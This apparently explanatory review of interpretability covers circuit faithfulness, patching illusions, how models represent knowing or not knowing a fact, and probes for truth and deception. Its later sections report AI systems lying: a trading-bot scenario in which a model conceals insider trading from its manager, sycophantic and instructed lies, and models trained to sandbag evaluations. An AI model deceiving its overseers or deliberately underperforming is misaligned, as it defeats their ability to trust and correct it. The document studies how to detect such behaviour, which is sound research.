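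The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, $\mathbb{E}[d_C]/\mathbb{E}[d_M]$, where $d_C$ and $d_M$ are the circuit's and the model's logit differences on one prompt. Averaging the ratios for each prompt, $\mathbb{E}[d_C/d_M]$, gave substantially higher scores. On a few prompts the ratio reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when $d_M$ is close to zero. The ratio also varied widely across more typical prompts, so the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

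To test whether one ablation method is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that are compiled from a program instead of trained, so the algorithm is known in advance. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and it has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which do not vary between prompts. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, whereas resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic discovery methods based on resampling against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and concluded that the methods made mistakes. All three methods perfectly recovered a reference circuit based on resampling.

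A circuit is well defined only relative to an ablation method. For the GPT-2 task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit should only explain which name it outputs. A figure such as "87% faithful" means little unless researchers also report how they obtained it.

### Causal scrubbing and random circuits

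Ablation can show that a component matters without showing that researchers have correctly described what it does. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests the description as well. Researchers write down a hypothesis about what information each component carries. They then replace the component's activation with one from a different prompt on which, according to the hypothesis, that information is the same. Components they consider irrelevant receive activations from random prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do the task as well as before.

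Wang and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind on their hypothesis that the output of the duplicate token heads and induction heads encodes where the repeated name first appeared, not what the name is. Patching in these heads' output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the positions differed, it had at least 88% of that effect.

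Full causal scrubbing is stricter because it treats every path through the model separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical. The test is also easy to pass with a vague hypothesis. If researchers say only that a component may depend on anything in the prompt, they cannot swap any prompts.

A faithfulness score also needs a baseline, because a random part of the model might do nearly as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) generated random circuits by adding paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. They then tested whether a proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of the random ones. The GPT-2 circuit passed easily, even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.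 So did another GPT-2 circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Neither circuit passed any of their three stricter tests:

- In the equivalence test, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
- In the independence test, once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should tell us nothing about the performance of the original model.
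- In the minimality test, removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path.

Two circuits from compiled transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small trained model passed the independence and minimality tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit that handles years, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that every head contributed something, but the two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than connections and could remove backup heads before testing a head.

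Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also limited evidence that a circuit is right. Both tests assume that it is and reject that assumption only if the data contradict it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a wrong circuit would pass. When they used resampled activations, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone, for both GPT-2 circuits. This did not happen with zero ablation. The damage from knocking out a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality by itself.

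### When patching opens a new path

Patching can also produce an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space along which patching changes the answer in the intended way. The search does not require that the model use this direction when nothing is patched.

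They illustrated the problem with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number $x$, sets its hidden units to $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also varies with $x$, but its weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Now patch from an input $x'$ along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values become

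$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\; \frac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch changed the answer exactly as if it had replaced the number in the third unit, which it never touched. The difference in the disconnected unit switched on the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked in an MLP layer for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching along a direction they found in the residual stream reduced the difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference between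 the names on average. After the same correction, the reduction was still 127.5%. Such illusions can easily arise in MLP layers. In this one, at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that people would find intuitive and desirable. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network partly supports the objection to the definition, because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, one can rotate its coordinates so that the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the number. They argue that this defence does not work for GPT-2, because the rotation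 there would have to mix separate components of the model.

How serious the problem is depends on what the researcher wants to know. Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction that opens a dormant path may still be useful for predicting or controlling a model's output. But it is poor evidence of how the model produces an answer without intervention, so it does little to support a claim that the model normally checks its statements for truth.

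A patch can activate a dormant path even when it stays within the normal range. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this can happen with a patch along one direction, which is never larger than the difference between the two natural activations. Comparing the patch with one of the whole component is a better but not decisive check. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, which reduced the logit difference by 123.6%. Patching components one at a time can also underestimate their effects if they work mainly in combination, as Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found in *Patches of Nonlinearity* for activations that carry an instruction.

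### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes its tests and the patches are sound, a different circuit might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, about 536 interpretations in terms of simple logic gates were consistent with each circuit's activations.

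Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether each input is the only true one. The researchers tested two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements. In networks with up to five neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

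A completeness test would probably reject some of the 85 circuits, because a circuit that omits a redundant route fails it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. That requirement would not settle which interpretation of a given circuit is right, and choosing the simplest interpretation did not single out one explanation in their experiments either. They also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each is useful for prediction or control. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a researcher deciding which neurons to monitor cannot rely on two explanations that place the same information in different neurons.

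These networks were tiny and did trivial tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale should explain why. In language models, the circuit found also depends on the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a standard discovery method returned markedly different circuits after researchers paraphrased the prompts.

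An attribution graph may misdescribe the original model, because the replacement model it is built from may reach the right output by a different mechanism. The best available check is to test the graph's predictions on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku, and to count only the effects that constrained patching does not guarantee. Even then, a successful intervention confirms only the part of the mechanism that it tested.

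### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers can also test an algorithm by looking for each of its intermediate values inside the network. For the GPT-2 task, one such value might be whether the repeated name came first or second. Researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the value. They then copy those coordinates from one prompt into another, translate back, and let the network finish running. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

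Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, which can rotate activations but do little computation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test is uninformative without this restriction, because a map of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that for any desired output each layer has some activation that would produce it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

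If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it and construct an activation that leads to the right answer. The map has then done the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models (EleutherAI, 2023) with 31 to 410 million parameters against an algorithm for the indirect-object task. They reached 100% accuracy with a non-linear map, even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, so a good linear match is still informative.

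Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore a sensible response, but it assumes that language models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents such a value non-linearly. It also cites small recurrent networks that represent information non-linearly, so the assumption may not always hold. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control with any kind of map, especially since researchers have found interpretable-looking features in random networks too.

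### Which discovery methods work

Researchers have many methods for finding circuits, and for years they tested them on different tasks with different metrics. *MIB* (2025) describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares these methods on common tasks. In its circuit track, each method ranks components by importance, and the benchmark scores how faithful the resulting circuits are at different sizes. The best-performing methods were attribution, which estimates the importance of each component, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep while preserving the model's output.

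The benchmark's other track tests how well methods find a particular value, such as the position of a name, in a model's activations. Methods that used labelled examples did best. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. SAEs can still suggest concepts that nobody thought to label.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Non-linear methods substantially improved scores for finding individual values. Sutter and colleagues' result makes this second improvement hard to interpret, because a higher score could mean either that the method found information stored non-linearly or that it did more of the computation itself.

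The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) concludes that circuit discovery and causal attribution give the strongest support for causal claims but also require the most resources. Methods that need fewer resources, such as looking for large activations, mainly show correlations. The survey recommends using them to generate hypotheses and screen components before running causal tests. A method's high rank on the benchmark is a reason to use it, but not to accept every circuit it returns, because the circuit track measures faithfulness and a faithful circuit can still be incomplete.

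### A checklist for circuit claims

A reader can ask the following questions of any claimed circuit.

1. Which model and which prompts did the researchers use, and how did they choose the prompts? A circuit found on one sentence template may not explain the same task in other words.
2. What did they put in place of the components they removed? The score should hold up under another reasonable choice, and on individual prompts as well as on average.
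3. How well did random circuits of the same size do? If the researchers trained a map or searched for a direction, they should also have tried it on a network with random weights.
4. Does the model still do the task without the circuit? If so, it has another route, and monitoring or disabling the circuit may not be enough.
5. How strong was the intervention? If a feature changes the answer only at many times its normal activity, it can influence the output but may not do so ordinarily. If patching one direction works but patching the whole component does not, the patch may have opened a dormant path.
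6. Did the researchers fix their labels and groups before they saw the effects of the interventions?
7. Did they intervene in the original model or only in a replacement, and did the set-up guarantee any of the effects?
8. What other explanation could produce the same results, and did any experiment distinguish between them?
9. Did the circuit lead to a correct prediction about new prompts, preferably including some on which the model should fail?

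## Do models track whether they know the answer?

Language models often make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this readily when it is only continuing a text. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", about an invented person, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. They point out that guessing is natural, because sentences like this in the training data usually name a sport. Later training teaches the assistant not to guess, and they looked for the circuit that suppresses the guesses.

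*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines self-knowledge as a model's ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know, which allows it to say "I don't know". But a model can recognise a person's name without knowing the fact a user asks for, and it may not admit that it doesn't know. There is good evidence that models recognise names, some evidence that they register whether they know a particular fact, and very little evidence that they are honest about not knowing.

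### A refusal that is on by default

In the attribution graph for the Batkin question, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and produced the apology. These "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information. Much of their input came from features that are active in almost any chat between a user and an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku declines unless something stops it. A group of "unknown name" features also promoted declining. Their inputs were the tokens of the name and a general feature for first names, so they seem to activate whenever a name appears.

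When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The second result is weaker because these replies are odd single words rather than refusals, although the user had asked for one word.

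Another prediction failed when turning on the "unknown name" features in the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline. It should have done so if those features help to cause refusals. The Jordan features may have kept suppressing the "can't answer" features despite the added activation, or the "unknown name" features may affect refusals less than the graph suggests.

Lindsey and colleagues' interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' activity on the original prompts, as in many of their other tests, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The features can control whether Haiku declines, but it is unclear how much they contribute at their usual levels.

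### A familiar author and the wrong paper

Haiku also made an error that the researchers had not induced. When a user asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When the user asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known and co-wrote the Haiku study, Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper of his.

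On the Batson question, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. Turning up the "known answer" features made Haiku invent a paper. On the Karpathy question, several of the features that had been active for Jordan were also active, but more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these down substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

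"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed its refusal to answer even though it did not know which papers he had written. If so, the label "known answer" overstates what the features detect, because they responded to a familiar person when the model did not know the answer. The explanation fits the result of the intervention, but it rests on a single error and a strong intervention.

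It also does not explain why Haiku chose that particular paper. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models tend to name more familiar things when they hallucinate, such as a better-known director for a film. However, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Both results are behavioural, but they suggest that fame alone does not determine which wrong answer a model gives.

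### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked at sparse autoencoder features on the last token of each name. For a feature $j$ and a type of name $t$, they computed

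$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t},$$

where $f$ is the proportion of names on which the feature is active. To find a general "unknown" feature, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They found the "known" feature in the same way with the subtraction reversed.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", an incorrect title for the film *12 Angry Men*. Such features were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended. But Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name between known and unknown, so their test gives little evidence about people like Karpathy, whom a model knows only in part.

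They next steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, which suggests that chat training reused a distinction the model had already learned. As with Haiku, the interventions were large, with the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream.

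In both studies, models distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and this distinction affected refusals. The studies differ on which features have the greater effect. In Gemma, pushing towards "unknown" worked much better than pushing towards "known". In Haiku, turning up the "known answer" features produced an invented answer, but turning up the "unknown name" features failed to produce a refusal. These results may not conflict, because the models, features and prompts all differed, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the two accounts as describing one circuit.

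Ferrando and colleagues also found that certain attention heads in Gemma move facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, and that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the name was known, so the direction interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer. Haiku's attribution graphs could not have shown such an effect, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

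### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in four Polish language models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The names belonged to famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe that read the activations before the answer began separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name scores above a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simpler measures of activation concentration separated famous names from obscure real ones almost as well, so the models were not just detecting names that looked made up. Invented names still seem to be a reasonable test, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones.

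Accuracy was far lower. Of 42 famous athletes, the largest model described 19 correctly in all five attempts, and the smallest described none. A more lenient standard raised the figures to 33 and 6. Separating correct from incorrect answers about the famous athletes was much harder than separating famous from invented names. The best probe reached 0.93, but results varied widely, and one probe did worse than would be expected of probes fitted to shuffled labels.

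Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there. To find such errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an incorrect answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

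In Llama 3 8B, three kinds of internal probe separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated hallucinations was 0.58 to 0.69. Associated hallucinations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so a detector may work worst on subjects that people ask about often.

Some of this resemblance follows from the definition, because Cheang and colleagues chose associated hallucinations that depend on the name, as correct answers do. They acknowledge this in the case of attention, but they also disturbed the activations on the name and at the end of the prompt, and found that the same layers mattered for both kinds of answer. A score of 0.69 is still better than guessing, so the activations may carry some information about correctness, but not enough to rely on.

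It is hard to define what it means for a model to know a fact. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied wrong answers from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of cases, they could read the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers, where it scored above the answers to similar questions, but the model chose something else. For most of the models, raising the correct token's support in the final layer to a level typical of successful answers made it the top-ranked token in most failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong. The models also answered some questions correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. A wrong answer, such as Haiku's about Karpathy, therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact.

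### Detecting invented details in longer answers

Researchers found Haiku's refusal circuit by studying the model's responses to one-line questions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of this kind come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Detectors have worked on a wider range of tasks, because building one only requires finding a useful signal, not explaining how the model uses it.

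Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors on models up to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. They had another model search the web and label names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not. A probe scored each token as the model wrote. Its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.87, or 0.90 when the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

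At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the better detector caught 72% of the unsupported ones. The labels were also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling process found about 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever the score became too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers when they reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount. Their method does not target false statements that connect real people or things, such as wrongly attributing a real paper to Karpathy.

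A detector trained on one model worked almost as well on text from another. In that case it read the activations of a model that had not written the text, so it could not have been detecting the writer's uncertainty. It may have detected names and details that were unfamiliar or implausible to the model reading them. The detector is useful for monitoring, but its accuracy is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, and it does not show whether a model is lying.

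### From not knowing to saying so

The Polish models almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented. The models' activations distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, so recognising that a name is unfamiliar does not by itself lead a model to say so.

Asking a model directly may not reveal whether it knows the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to questions about known names made "Yes" less likely, so the features have some influence on what the model reports about itself. They caution that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts about named things. They also found a separate feature in an earlier Gemma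 model that distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on texts about undisclosed or unknown information, which suggests that it represents uncertainty more generally, but they did not show that it causes refusals.

Training a model to decline works better for unfamiliar subjects. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline on unassociated hallucinations, it declined on 82% of new cases of that kind but only 28% of associated ones. It also declined on 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%. An honest model would decline because it lacks the particular fact, however familiar the subject, but these models had mostly learned a cruder criterion.

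Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the decision itself in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions could be answered, while others had no definite answer or came with too little information. For each question they measured

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} z_c(x) - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} z_a(x),$$

where $z$ is a token's logit just before the answer begins, $\mathcal{A}$ contains tokens that start phrases such as "Don't know", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all other tokens. A positive value means that the model prefers to answer. On average, it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

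The push towards answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model finally declined. The push towards declining came later and was often too weak. This looks like the reverse of Haiku's circuit, where refusal is the default. The questions and measures were different, so each account could be correct for the model it describes, but language models in general may not make this decision the way Haiku does.

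Nguyen and colleagues' labels for the components are only partly convincing. Removing the components they call commitment-promoting should have produced more refusals, but it mostly turned refusals into answers. They attribute this to these components carrying much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. A small classifier using the circuit's components was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own preference. With randomly chosen components, it did no better than the models. The circuit therefore contains information about answerability that the models do not fully use. The study did not cover wrong answers to questions that have a right answer.

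## Do models represent truth and their own lies?

To lie, a model has to state something that it represents as false. Haiku may have been mistaken rather than lying when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. Researchers have trained many probes to separate true statements from false ones, or honest replies from dishonest ones. These probes are often almost perfect on texts similar to their training data, but several properties usually vary together in such data. If a model tells a user that Paris is in Germany and a probe flags the sentence, the probe could be detecting any of four things, which lead to different predictions about other sentences.

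| If the probe detects that... | it should... |
| --- | --- |
| the statement is false | also flag false statements that the model mistakenly accepts |
| the model believes the statement is false | not flag those mistakes, but flag the statement even in openly fictional dialogue |
| a prompt told the model to lie | also flag true statements made under the same prompt |
| the model intends to mislead somebody | not flag fiction, but flag lies that nobody asked for |

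### Truth directions

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found directions that separated true statements from false ones without using labels. Their method took pairs of contradictory statements and searched for a direction consistent with exactly one of each pair being true. A year later, Marks and Tegmark used labelled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and a simpler calculation, the difference between the average activations of the two groups,

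$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

They read the activations at places where patching had changed the output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that their direction worked across topics and sentence structures.

Poulis and colleagues then looked for such directions at every layer of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like the one about Paris was almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same kind of probe misclassified nearly every sentence in layers 4 to 10 and worked well only in the middle layers. The early probes may have been detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which predicts whether a sentence is true unless it contains "not".

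The best layer also depended on the task. A truth direction appeared in early layers for statements about one or two cities, but in much later layers for sums and for claims about how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. Referring to a model's truth direction without giving the layer, task and prompt is therefore misleading. These experiments also cannot separate truth from belief, because the statements were labelled by whether they are correct, and the models' beliefs about facts such as the location of Paris presumably match those labels.

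Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked well on the others. They then built two datasets in which honesty and literal truth come apart:

- In the first, the model answered a science question and then received it again from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which it did 8.5% of the time, this counted as a sycophantic lie.
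- In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement now went against what the user expected, so the researchers counted it as the lie.

Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets, barely better than guessing. On the second dataset, a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for whether the model was doing what the user expected should have scored close to 1. The probes apparently detected neither property reliably.

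A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that training on one kind of truth may find a mixture of them. They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe $w_A$ would work on another probe's dataset by comparing it with that probe, $w_B$, using

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

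where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so its success is not very surprising. The ordinary angle between the probes was a much worse guide. Two probes can be almost perpendicular and still agree about most texts, which weakens the argument that perpendicular probes show separate notions of truth.

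Chat training seems to have made sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### The heads behind an instructed lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) looked for the components that make a model lie on request. They tested Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat on true-or-false statements easy enough for a model a tenth of its size to classify confidently. Its accuracy was above 95% with the best prompts asking for honesty and often below 5% with the best prompts asking for lies. Confusion would give an accuracy of about 50%, so to be wrong this consistently the model has to work out the correct answer and reverse it.

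The researchers trained a probe on the output of every attention head to predict whether the statement was true. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained under the honest prompt were still about 90% accurate under the lying prompt. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell, in some cases to 10%, and the probes for the two prompts pointed in opposite directions. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates this estimate in layers 19 to 23. The late probes may instead have been detecting the next word, because the model was about to write "True" or "False" and the lying prompt reverses that word.

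Patching provided stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the outputs of all the heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run, over the last 25 tokens, accuracy rose from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time on 50 statements about science and found 46 heads, 0.9% of the total, whose omission lowered accuracy. Copying only these heads' outputs raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of science statements. Copying them in the other direction, from the lying run into the honest one, reduced accuracy from 96% to 20%. The same heads worked on other topics and prompts, but unevenly. With the original prompts, copying their outputs into the lying run raised accuracy to 72% on statements about companies but only 40% on statements about inventions.

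Among studies of lying, this one comes closest to finding a circuit. It identifies a small set of attention heads and shows that changing them can turn lies into honest answers and vice versa. But it does not show what information each head takes in, what it outputs or how the heads are connected. The copied activations may have carried the instruction to be honest or the honest answer itself. Patching from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value would help distinguish the two.

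It is also unclear whether these heads are involved in deceiving people. One of the lying prompts only instructed the model to write "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. The heads might reverse an answer whenever the model is instructed to, even when the user knows it is doing so.

Other work also finds that only a few heads matter. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that zeroing the outputs of a few heads in layers 13 and 15 of Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at lying, whereas most heads in those layers contributed very little. The earlier test showed only that putting the right values into heads can change the answer, while this one shows that lying depended on the heads. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching single heads had the largest effects in layers 13 to 15.

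### From instructed lies to strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe trained on simple instructed lies would also detect deception that serves a goal. Using Llama 3.3 70B, they presented the same factual claims under both an honest and a deceptive instruction, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations on every token. Because the claims are the same in both cases, the probe could tell them apart by detecting the instruction, but not by learning which words appear in lies.

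The probes were tested on replies that the model wrote itself. In the best-known scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip company policy forbids it to use. It may trade on the tip anyway, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Nobody tells the bot to lie, so a probe that detected only an explicit instruction to lie should have failed there. Other tests involved role-played lying and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The probes generalised surprisingly well to such scenarios.

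A second type of probe appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?", supplied the answer "No", and read the activations at that point. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that it separated deceptive replies from control replies almost perfectly. The main failure was that some probes responded to scenarios about deception even when the reply was not deceptive. Such a probe would raise false alarms in a bank's fraud department, where honest replies about deception are routine.

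Ying and colleagues tested their own probes on the insider trading, sandbagging and role-play data and found that transfer depended on which datasets were used for training and testing. Both their probes and those from earlier work failed on sycophantic lies and on the dataset with reversed expectations. Success on insider trading therefore does not show that a probe has found a general sign of dishonesty.

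A blind audit for sandbagging also had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Deception probes gave clearly elevated scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar. On another, Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it was given the password that made it perform normally. Harmless habits that the first team trained into some models, such as using double negatives, set off false alarms.

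In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text at four model sizes, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles not in the training data. Kumar takes this to mean that narrow training data caused the failure, not a basic limit of the method.

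### Liars' Bench

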